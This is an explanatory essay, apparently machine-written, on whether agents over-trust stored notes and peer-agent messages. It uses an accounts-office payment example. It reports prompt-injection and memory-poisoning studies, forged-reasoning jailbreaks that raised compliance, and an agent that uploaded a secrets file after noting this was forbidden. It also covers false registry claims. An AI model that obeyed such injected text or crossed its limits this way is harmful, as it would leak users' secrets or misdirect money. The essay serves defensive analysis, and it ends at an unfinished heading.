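# Whether trust in internal memory and inter-agent messages is a general vulnerability in agent architectures

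## How memory and messages from other agents reach the model

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the text it produces can send an email, change a file or move money. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and some work in groups and send each other messages. The model receives both notes and messages as text to act on, and an agent may rely on them more than their true origin warrants. Whether that is a weakness of agent architectures in general, or only of particular models and designs, depends partly on how the text reaches the model and what information about its origin is still attached when it arrives.

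An accounts office might use two agents: a clerk agent that reads the office inbox and keeps notes on suppliers, and a payments agent that can make bank transfers but cannot open the inbox. On Monday the clerk agent reads an email saying that a supplier's bank account has changed, and it stores the new account number as a note. On Thursday, in a new session, it tells the payments agent that the account is verified, although nobody has phoned the supplier. The system handles the note and the message the same way whether the email is honest or fraudulent.

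### One step of an agent

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, but an agent's decisions have to build on one another. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that the software around the model must therefore send enough of the history and the current state with every call for the next decision to make sense. The context is all the text that goes into one call. Besides the history, it can hold general instructions, a list of available tools, the results of earlier actions, goals and plans, and material from long-term memory.

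On Monday morning the clerk agent's context begins with system instructions from the operator, the company that runs the agent, followed by a staff member's request to go through the inbox. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. The software runs the tool, appends the output (here, the email) to the context and calls the model again with everything so far. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the same loop, which repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

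The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes system instructions, user requests, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning as a single continuous stream, which role tags divide into parts. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the tags for the company's gpt-oss models. Special tokens mark the start of each message, the end of its header and the end of the message, and the header names the role. In one example, the sequence contains the system message, the developer's list of tools, the user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's reply. The sequence ends with a tag that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there.

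Peleg Pelc and colleagues count four roles in current interfaces: system, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI has a fifth, developer, for whoever builds an application on the model. The roles also determine whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Strictly speaking, a role tag records where the software put a text. The application, never the model, sets the role, and OpenAI notes that developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant did not generate.

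Developers decide how the software fills the context. Peleg Pelc and colleagues diagram three versions of the same simple tool loop, which differ in where the list of tools appears and whether the model's past reasoning stays in the history. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, whose software assembles even the system instructions at run time, combining a core text with the sections that the situation calls for and a block of facts about the environment.

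### Persistent memory

Persistent memory is a store outside the context, with one function that writes to it and another that retrieves from it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, give the scheme in symbols. Let Mₜ be the contents of the store after session t, and xₜ the user's request in that session. Let τₜ be the record of the whole session: the request, the agent's actions, what came back from its tools, and its final answer. Then

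Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The write function U takes the old store and the session's record, τₜ, and produces the new store. The record includes tool results, so U can use Monday's email when it writes the clerk agent's notes. The retrieval function ρ takes the new request and the store as the previous session left it, and selects text, cₜ. The software joins cₜ to the request before the model starts to reason.

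Both functions can be simple or elaborate. Of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. A retrieved note may therefore share little wording with anything the agent read earlier. Retrieval may simply be a search for the few entries whose numerical representations are closest to that of the request.

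In MemoryDojo, the software writes to the store once, at the end of each session. Other designs give the model a tool and let it choose what to write and when. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, describes a design in which the model can view, create, edit, rename and delete entries, while the developer supplies the storage.

Designs also differ in what triggers a memory read. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two methods that its coding agent, Claude Code, combines. The agent keeps an index file of its own notes, and the software inserts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. Longer notes are kept in topic files, which the model opens with its ordinary file tools when it needs them. If the clerk agent worked this way and the new account number were in the index, the number would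 be in the context of every session, including one about office furniture. If the number were instead in a topic file on the supplier, it would reach the model only after a call to open that file, and the context would show the call next to the file's contents. MemoryDojo's design is in between, because the software retrieves memories automatically but the request determines which ones.

### Compaction

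A context can also fill up within one session. In He's demonstration, an agent reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, roughly 329,000 in all. A model accepts a limited number of tokens per call, and its recall gets worse as the context grows. Compaction replaces the long history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from there. Anthropic's version starts by default at 150,000 tokens.

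Compaction summarizes the whole transcript, including user messages, the model's own messages, tool calls, tool results and earlier summaries, and He calls the result "lossy by design". Role tags in the transcript separate a person's instruction from a line on a web page, but the summary can put both in the same paragraph. If the clerk agent's context fills up after it has read the email and before it has written the note, it will write the note from a summary of the email.

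Tool-result clearing is a less drastic way to save space. It removes old tool outputs but leaves a placeholder and the record of each call, so the model can fetch the material again. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT truncates conversations that have grown too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. Files stored outside the context are unaffected by any of these methods. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk and inserts it into the context again, but an instruction given only in conversation may be lost.

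### Messages between agents

Systems with several agents use a few common layouts and, in practice, mix them. In a supervisor-and-workers layout, a main agent hands out tasks and collects the results. Claude Code's subagents work this way, each with its own context and returning a result to the agent that called it. In a pipeline, each agent's output is the next one's input. The accounts office is a pipeline of two agents. A longer one might have one agent extract the figures from an invoice, a second check them against the order and a third book the payment. In an open network, any agent can write to any other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature close to this, in which a lead session starts several teammates that message one another directly. Each teammate has a mailbox, which is a file on disk, and the team shares a task list.

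Agents can also affect one another without sending messages if they share memory, since one agent can write a note that another retrieves. They may share memory simply because of where the files are stored. Claude Code keeps one directory of notes per code repository, so separate sessions working on the same repository on one machine read and write the same notes.

Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* covers messages between sessions that one person runs side by side. The receiving model gets the text between two tool calls, or at the start of a new turn if the session was idle. It also gets the sender's name and, usually, an address for replies, but not the sender's conversation history or files. The software tells the receiving model that the message comes from another session and not from the user, and it does not accept such a message as an answer to a pending permission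 request.

### No role tag of their own

None of the four usual roles, or of OpenAI's five, is for memory or for messages from a peer agent, meaning another agent in the same system that is neither the user nor the operator. Software therefore has to put this text under a role meant for something else, and products differ in which role they use.

Claude Code puts the file of standing instructions that people write for the agent in a user message after the system prompt. When the model opens a topic file itself, the contents arrive as a tool result. MemoryDojo places retrieved notes directly before the user's request. OpenAI's definition of the user role allows this, since it covers input from end users and also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

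Messages from other agents also reach the model in different parts of its input. When a supervisor starts a worker through a tool call, it gets the worker's report back as the output of that call. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents from different makers, has two message roles, "user" and "agent". Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)*, the client, which initiates requests, may be an application or an agent. Google Cloud's *Role*, a reference page for its data agents, defines the user role only as communication from client to server. A "user" message may therefore not come from a person. These roles apply to messages sent between agents, and the receiving software still has to decide which role tag the model will get. According to *multi agent messaging*, an unsigned set of notes on Claude Code's agent teams, the software inserts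 teammates' messages as turns that look as if the user had sent them. That is thin evidence, but it would fit with the lack of a more suitable role for messages from other agents.

Developers can partly make up for this inside a message by putting a heading above retrieved notes or the sender's name above another agent's text. OpenAI's message format also distinguishes plain text from untrusted text. But none of these is a standard tag for the agent's own earlier notes or for messages from other agents.

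### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Ye and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack in which low-privilege content takes on the authority of a higher-privilege role. This includes a user imitating the system's instructions. For agents, the usual case is text from an outsider, for instance in a web page or email, that the model treats as an instruction. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that the agent uses it later.

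An injection works through the context, so its effect ends with the session unless the agent stores something from it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that falls for it may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the supposed preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left the context. In the benchmark, the researchers isolate this lasting effect by planting a text once, starting each later session with a fresh context, and measuring the agent's behaviour only in those later sessions, where the text can act only through memory.

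Attackers often use an injection to poison the memory store, but they can also poison it without one. If Monday's email is fraudulent, it may contain no instructions, only a false statement about a bank account.

### What each agent has to go on

By Thursday the accounts office has produced three contexts that matter, and they overlap very little.

| | In the context | Not in the context |
|---|---|---|
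| Clerk agent, Monday | Its instructions, the request to go through the inbox, the full email with the sender's address as displayed | Any proof of who wrote the email, any confirmation from the supplier |
| Clerk agent, Thursday | Its instructions, the day's request, the note with the new account number | The email, its own reasoning on Monday, and the fact that the number came from an email, unless the note includes it |
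| Payments agent, Thursday | Its instructions, the clerk agent's message that the account is verified | The email, the note, whether anyone checked anything |

The payments agent is in a common position. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical chain in which one agent extracts the wrong user number from a conversation and passes it on. The next agent lacks the context that would reveal the mistake, so it looks up the wrong person's account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, distinguishes what causes an action from what supports it, and a false memory item can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, the clerk agent's note will cause the transfer even if the number is wrong.

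The missing facts may still exist. The inbox probably still holds the email, and the office may keep logs of both sessions. The clerk agent could open the email again on Thursday, and the payments agent could write back to ask who verified the account and how. Each step happens only if a model produces the tool call or the software requires it.

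## What it means for an agent to trust a text

If the payments agent sends money to the new account because the clerk agent called the account verified, it has trusted the clerk agent's message. That could mean the payments agent treated a claim as true, did what the message asked, believed the message came from the clerk agent, or accepted the clerk agent's authority to decide where the money goes. Each kind of trust can go wrong separately, so a safeguard against one failure may not prevent another.

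### Belief, obedience, authenticity and authority

Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true. This definition implies nothing about the model's inner states. For example, the payments agent believes that the account is verified if it would have held the payment back without the statement saying so. An agent obeys a text if it does something because the text says to do it. An email that states a new account number without giving any instruction can therefore mislead an agent that obeys only its user.

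A text is authentic if it comes from the party it names. A source has authority over a particular decision if it has the right to determine it. Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper writes from her own address and mistypes a digit of the account number. Her email is authentic, and she is the right person to say where the supplier wants its money, but the number is wrong. A stricter check of her identity would not catch the error. Now suppose the supplier's driver has heard about the change and emails the correct number under his own name. His email is authentic and true, but he has no right to redirect his employer's income. The email gives the office a good reason to phone the supplier, but if the office paid on his word alone, the money would reach the right account only by luck.

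The same gap between authenticity and authority arises when people log in to a company's agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The system has verified the employee's identity. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs access for administrative work.

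Model developers publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Tool outputs, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. Plain text in a user message has the user's authority. If software puts a retrieved note or another agent's message there without marking it as quoted, the rules taken literally give that text the user's authority, even though the user didn't write it.

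Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reserves authority for "principals", the parties whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. An agent that starts subagents is a principal for them, but it should treat what they send back as information. The clerk agent's message would therefore be a principal's instruction if it had started the payments agent as its subagent, but not if the two were peers, even though the clerk agent has the same information about the supplier in both cases.

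### Authority depends on the decision

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what it was derived from. For a tool call, Wang and colleagues want that record to connect the sources, the values passed to the tool, the output and whatever later uses the output. In the accounts office, the record for the transfer would trace the account number in the bank request back to the clerk agent's message, then to its note, and then to Monday's email. A trust label is a judgement, based on that record, about what the information may be used for.

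An agent must be able to trust a text for some purposes and not for others. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Both values go into the same tool call, so a rule that allows or blocks the whole call must either forbid useful work or let text on the page change the recipient. The paper therefore assigns a role to each argument of a tool. It classifies recipients, web addresses, file paths and accounts as targets, which need a more trusted source than the body of a message does.

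The same holds for memory. The clerk agent's note on the supplier might record that the supplier's invoices arrive as scanned images and that its account number has changed. The agent can reasonably rely on the note to choose a tool for opening the invoice, because if the note is wrong, the tool fails and the agent tries another. It should not rely on the note to decide who receives the money, even though the note's origin is the same in both cases.

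How much authority a request needs also depends on whether it asks for more caution or less. Under Anthropic's rules, the model should be wary of text in a user's message that claims, without verification, to come from the operator, but less wary if the text asks for more caution. By that reasoning, an unsigned message asking the payments agent to hold a transfer until someone has phoned the supplier needs less authority than one asking it to release the transfer.

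An agent can take the wrong value from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a report to her manager. The agent instead takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and nobody has tampered with it, but the user never authorized that recipient. In a test with 50 such substitutions, a check based only on provenance let every call through. The check also needs to compare the call with the user's request.

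### The confused deputy

Computer security has a much older example of a program using its authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics for the company, so it had permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler used that permission to write there and destroyed the records.

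The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, because the company had granted it that right for another purpose. Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and its inability to specify which one it was using for which file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had one. An office could apply the idea by letting the clerk agent pass references to approved payees instead of account numbers. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later gave the first formal characterization of programs free of this flaw and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns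 what untrusted inputs may influence.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. An agent that acts on a peer's request can meet all four. The clerk agent cannot make transfers, the payments agent can, and it makes one because the clerk agent wrote to it. But every proper payment in that office also meets these conditions, since the payments agent exists to pay on the clerk agent's request. Hardy's compiler meets them too when it writes its statistics, as the company wanted it to.

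The test does not consider what the deputy's power is for. The office lets the clerk agent report which invoices are due, but not choose which account receives the money. Paying a known supplier based on the clerk agent's report is therefore ordinary delegation. If the payments agent accepts a new account on the clerk agent's word, it uses its own power over the bank to carry out a decision the clerk agent had no right to make. Who can write to an agent, who can authorize an action and which program carries it out are separate matters. The payments agent's context shows only that a message arrived, not whether the sender had the authority to decide what it says.

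Agents also differ from the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences: an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text in front of it, authority is spread across people, operators, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call. In its worked example, a user lets an agent summarize invoices from an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with valid credentials. The bank can confirm which program made the call, but not that an email caused it.

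Some researchers use the term "confused deputy" more loosely. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent with legitimate powers that injected content steers towards an attacker's goal, even if the attacker never addressed the agent. This definition fits an agent that follows hidden instructions in an email, but it is strained when the email contains only a false account number, because nobody has requested anything.

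### Fixed permissions and changing trust

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, traces many failures to a "trust-authorization mismatch". An agent typically gets its permissions once, at the start, and keeps them, even though how far its decisions can be trusted changes with every text it reads. An agent that can make bank payments, for example, can still make them after reading a hostile web page.

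They divide an agent's work into forming beliefs, generating an intention and obtaining permission, and propose that software allow an action only if

trust in the beliefs × trust in the intention ÷ risk of the action ≥ a threshold.

The proposed scheme bases trust in the agent's beliefs on their provenance, the model's certainty and whether repeated reasoning gives consistent answers. Risk is the highest of three scores, for the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action and how far its effects could spread. In one worked example, an advertisement contains an instruction to make a bank transfer, which the agent can read but people cannot see. Under fixed permissions, the agent may read the screen and open the banking app, so the transfer can go ahead. Under the proposed scheme, the belief gets 0.09, the intention 0.3 and the transfer a risk of 1.0. The result is 0.027,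 below the threshold of 1.5, so the system asks the user to confirm.

The useful addition is that permission should depend on what the agent has read since it received its powers. The arithmetic is less convincing. Shi and colleagues assigned the scores themselves to illustrate the scheme. If trust scores cannot exceed 1, as in their examples, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach 1.5, so the system would ask for confirmation even when the user had ordered the transfer directly. Always asking may be sensible for bank transfers, but then the trust scores don't affect the decision.

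A single score also can't show who may decide what. Shi and colleagues rank an internal knowledge base above the open internet, and internal tool results above third-party ones. The clerk agent's note is internal, so it would get a high score unless the software carried over the low score of the email it was based on.

They also prove that no procedure can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever try something forbidden. A tool gate, which sits outside the model, can still check each action when the agent requests it. It can reliably refuse all transfers above a limit, for example, but it cannot determine from a list of permissions whether a permitted transfer is going to the right person.

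### Standing

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a case closely parallel to the false email without instructions. An agent must choose one of two software packages from a public registry, where publishers write their own descriptions. One publisher falsely states that the rival package is no longer being developed. The publisher's account is genuine, the text contains no instructions, and the agent is doing what its user wants. Louck and colleagues distinguish this from a confused deputy because the agent acts for its own user, on a premise that the attacker supplied.

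They ask whether the publisher has standing, meaning that its verified identity entitles it to make this claim about this subject. Let s be the speaker, u the subject of the claim and p the kind of claim. Then the claim is admissible if

s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p),

where AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform has designated for claims of that kind. A publisher may describe its own package, and the registry may mark any package as deprecated. The rule does not ask whether the claim is true. That makes it practical, because a registry knows who published each entry but often has no record that would settle whether work on a package has stopped. Software still has to extract the subject and the claim from ordinary prose, usually with a language model, and that step can fail.

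Louck and colleagues take from older authorization logics the distinction between what someone said and what is known. A publisher's claim establishes only that the publisher made it. With the false claim present, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 test pairs, even when the researchers presented each description as a statement by its publisher. The model repeated the attribution but still reasoned as if the claim were true. Adding a warning that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced the number to 51.

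The attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases when the package had a valid signature, and in 36 replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only who had published the package, which was never in doubt. Removing the claim worked much better. Software that deleted claims their source had no standing to make stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded, and it changed none of 348 choices between honest entries. Across 13 other models, the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, ranging from none of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo.

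The rule works only if the agent can reliably identify the speaker. A supplier has standing to state its own account number, so an email from its hijacked mailbox would pass. A publisher's claims about its own product would also pass, even if they were false. The rule is harder to apply to memory because, as Louck and colleagues point out, a memory record carries no publisher identity. By Thursday, the clerk agent's note contains the account number but not who stated it. The payments agent knows that the clerk agent sent the message saying the account was verified, but the clerk agent has standing to say so only if it made the check or has a record from whoever did.

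### When reliance is a vulnerability

Agents have to rely on texts they cannot check, as people do. Reliance becomes a vulnerability when three conditions hold together:

- a party without the right to make the decision can affect the channel that the text comes through;
- the agent relies on the content more than that party is due;
- this reliance can change an action.

The bookkeeper's typing error may send money to a stranger, but it is an honest error by someone entitled to give the number. The misdirected report in Ameur and colleagues' example is also an honest error if the agent picked the wrong entry. If an outsider or an unauthorized colleague can edit the directory, the agent's reliance on it is a vulnerability. An error and an attack may do the same harm, and a phone call or a confirmation by the user might prevent either. Their expected frequency differs, because an attacker can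 look for the weak point and use it repeatedly.

An agent can be justified in relying on a colleague even when the result is bad. Suppose the office requires an employee to call the supplier on a number already on file, and only the employee who makes the call can enter the result in a log. The payments agent may then rely on the log without phoning again. If the employee misheard a digit, the payment goes to the wrong account, but the agent still trusted the log only as much as the procedure justified. Anthropic's rules similarly allow reasonable trust in the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault.

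How much an agent should rely on a party is a policy decision that can't be determined from the text or its provenance. Somebody has to decide that an email is enough to update a delivery address but not to change a bank account. Studies of attacks usually build that decision into their definition of a successful attack, for example by counting any transfer to an account the user did not name.

Actions matter because a false belief may have no consequences. If the clerk agent only wrote a weekly summary for a manager, the wrong number could appear in it without any money being sent. Because anyone can email the inbox, the accounts office meets all three conditions once the payments agent acts on what the clerk agent tells it. It meets them even in a week when the email is genuine, the supplier is paid and the logs show an ordinary transfer.

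## Why models misjudge where text comes from

The supplier's money is misdirected only if the payments agent gives the clerk agent's message more weight than an unverified email deserves. A model might do that because it fails to identify where a text came from, or because it identifies the source but relies on it too much. Developers train models to rank sources, but this works only if the models can tell the sources apart, and Ye and colleagues argue that they often cannot.

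### Training models to rank sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts, with example answers and human feedback. Under such a ranking, if a tool result such as a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's files, and this conflicts with the user's request, the agent should follow the user's request.

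Models learn much the same ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that chat logs and records of agents at work mostly show assistants following the system prompt. A model trained on them learns to give system and user text more influence than tool output, even if nobody designed the data to have this effect.

Later work has added privilege levels and training data. The 2026 paper that summarizes Wallace's method trains models on five levels and borrows a rule from older computer security that a lower level may not overwrite a higher one. It found a trade-off between generality and specialization, so five levels were not simply better than three. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training dataset meant to improve the hierarchy in frontier models. Other methods listed in *IH-Benchmark* (2026) train models to ignore instructions embedded in data, or mark each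 segment of the input inside the model. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that existing work ties privilege to a few role labels (system above user above tool) and that training then fixes those labels.

Memory and peer agents therefore have no settled place in the ranking of sources. A retrieved note may repeat a user's preference, a line from an email or the model's own guess, and the software may deliver any of these under a user tag or a tool tag. The model then ranks the text by its tag rather than its origin. Tests can also leave out these sources. IHEval, an earlier benchmark that *IH-Benchmark* describes, covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs, but has no category for retrieved notes or messages from peers. It also supplies the tool calls and their outputs in advance, so the model never has to act on what it reads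 and then deal with the result.

With more tiers, a developer could give stored notes their own rank. But a rank applies equally to every decision, and the clerk agent's note deserves more trust for opening an invoice than for paying one.

### Published rules on other agents and stored notes

The rules that developers publish go further than the training papers, but they also leave much to the model's judgement. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent may start subagents only if its instructions explicitly authorize that. It must then ensure that they, and any subagents they start, stay within the scope it agreed with its user and respect later changes, including a request to stop. This requirement doesn't address how far the first agent should believe what a subagent reports.

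OpenAI's rule on project files comes closest to covering stored notes. When a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, the model should follow relevant instructions in the project's AGENTS or README files, even though they arrive as tool output and would otherwise have no authority. The model has to judge how trustworthy each file is. An AGENTS file in the current directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this clarification to October 2025, and the entries for December 2025 and August 2026 mention no further change to the ranking.

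An agent could easily mistake its own notes for trustworthy files because they are kept in the project folder. A file's location is a reasonable clue to who controls it, but a poor one to where its contents came from. If the clerk agent copies an account number from an email into its notes file, the number moves from an inbox that anyone can write to into a folder that seems to belong to the office.

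OpenAI also has a rule that when an instruction's provenance is unclear, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. In one of its examples, a user tells the model to follow a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The model should notice the instruction to switch off two-factor authentication and ask the user to confirm. It can notice because the instruction is strange, but a new account number on a supplier's record is ordinary, and the note gives the model no sign that its provenance is unclear.

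Anthropic's rule that a subagent's output is information, not an instruction, is similarly limited. Under this rule, the receiving model need not obey the output, but whether it should believe the output is left open. Anthropic also notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit its constitution, so the published rules may not describe a system that includes one of them.

It is hard to say how closely models follow such rules inside agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. The later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's own compliance tests, but those tests cover text-only interactions and do not yet include agentic settings.

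### Measuring which role a text registers as

To follow any of these rules, a model must first track who is speaking. Ye and colleagues looked for that information in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Real conversations are poor material for this because style varies with the tag. Text under the user tag looks like questions and text under the reasoning tag sounds like analysis, so a classifier trained on real conversations could learn the style and ignore the tag.

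The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They added random filler where needed so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. On the resulting 1,250 sequences they trained a role probe, a linear classifier that estimates the probability of each role r from a token's hidden state h:

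P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ).

Training sets the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. Because the text is the same for every role, the probe can learn only the difference that the tags make. The researchers excluded the tag tokens and accepted a probe only if it also recognized the roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training. A passage's reasoning score is the probability of the reasoning role, averaged over the passage's tokens, and the scores for the other roles are calculated the same way.

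They then ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had a reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the same text still had a reasoning score of 85% and a user score of only 2%.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters: two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Inside tool tags, user-written text still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. The models' own answers scored even higher for their original role, at 85% to 98% assistant. The pattern held from early to late layers.

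For the system role, the text's position had the effect that style had for the other roles. Untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% as system text, while a properly tagged system prompt that started at token 100 scored about 5%. The researchers ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b and warn that training on system prompts differs considerably between models.

These scores do not prove that the model lacks an internal boundary between roles, which is the reading Ye and colleagues prefer. The probe finds the direction in which neutral text shifts when its tag changes. Style evidently shifts text in the same direction, but the tag could still leave a trace elsewhere in the hidden state. A probe trained on text whose style and tag conflict would be a stricter test. The scores are also hard to interpret because a conversation pasted into a tool result does contain one party's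 questions and another's answers. A model that correctly followed who was speaking inside the transcript might get the same scores as one that mistook the transcript for live conversation. The models' subsequent behavior is therefore better evidence than the scores alone.

### From confused roles to actions

Ye and colleagues tested how models respond to forged reasoning, which is outside text that imitates the target model's reasoning style and argues that a forbidden request is allowed. They first added it to 313 harmful requests in ordinary user messages, and counted an attempt as successful if a second model judged that the answer gave what the request asked for. The forgery raised compliance among six OpenAI models from between 0% and 4% to about 60% on average. The GPT-5 models were the most resistant, at 17% to 52%, while o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models exceeded 80%.

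The paper also tests forged reasoning on agents. The agents had to summarize 100 web pages, each with hidden text telling them to upload a file of passwords and keys. An attack counted as successful if the agent attempted the upload. The hidden command alone worked in at most 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. With forged reasoning added, it worked in 56% to 70%. In one run shown in the paper, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed before doing so anyway.

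Two variations suggest that models identify their own reasoning by its style. Forgeries with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. A model that treated the argument as someone else's would presumably have detected its flaws. When a second model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score was 79% for the forged passages, 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. Across all 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. In a blog post on another paper, Willison (2026) also reports that models seem much more likely to follow instructions that end up in their reasoning traces.

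The experiment closest to ordinary prompt injection used no forged reasoning. The researchers put the same command, to upload a secret file, in 212 different framings and hid these versions in web pages that an agent based on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize. Some framings attributed the command to the user, some to a tool or the assistant, and some gave no source. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file in 2% of cases where the command had the lowest user scores and in 70% where it had the highest.

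The user score predicted success even after the researchers controlled for the declared role. They included this control because framings that name the user might be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the hidden states. In their regression, a score ten points higher was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. The score is therefore hard to dismiss as a by-product of the wording, at least in this one small model.

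### Knowing the source and ignoring it

Earlier studies moved instructions between the system and user roles and found that the output often stayed the same. The model may have missed the change, or it may have registered the change and ignored the ranking of the roles. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the failure in terms closer to the second explanation, saying that the model can "internally overweight" the lower-priority request. More training on the ranking should help if models know the sources and weigh them badly, but if they confuse the sources, that training teaches them to apply a rule to labels they misread.

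Ye and colleagues also have some direct evidence of confusion here. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, and used the model's hidden states before it wrote anything to predict whether it would follow the user. The ratio of system score to user score gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens in the prompt. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen case where the model followed the user above one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The role scores help predict the outcome, but an AUC of 0.74 leaves plenty of room for other causes.

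In Ye and colleagues' tests of the larger gpt-oss-120b, questions from users scored 85% as user text even inside tool tags, yet the model obeyed the plain hidden command in at most 2% of attempts. Hidden commands may score lower than chat questions (they averaged 51% on gpt-oss-20b), but even so, something other than the ability to tell roles apart seems to have protected the model. Ye and colleagues think the model had memorized that requests to upload secret files are typical of attacks. They consider this defence brittle because each new kind of attack has to be learned separately, and because a model that is suspicious of every upload will also hesitate when its own user asks for one. Memorization would help the accounts office very little, because a payment to a supplier's account looks like the payments agent's normal work.

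Role confusion also cannot explain every case of misplaced reliance. In Louck and colleagues' test with software packages, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly stated the source of a false claim but relied on the claim anyway. Role confusion best explains obedience, where a model mistakes an outsider's command for its user's or an outsider's argument for its own. It explains belief less well, because a model that correctly identifies an email as outside data is still supposed to use the data, and the email's role doesn't determine how much of it the model should accept. Both kinds of failure probably occur, sometimes in the same agent.

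### Newer models

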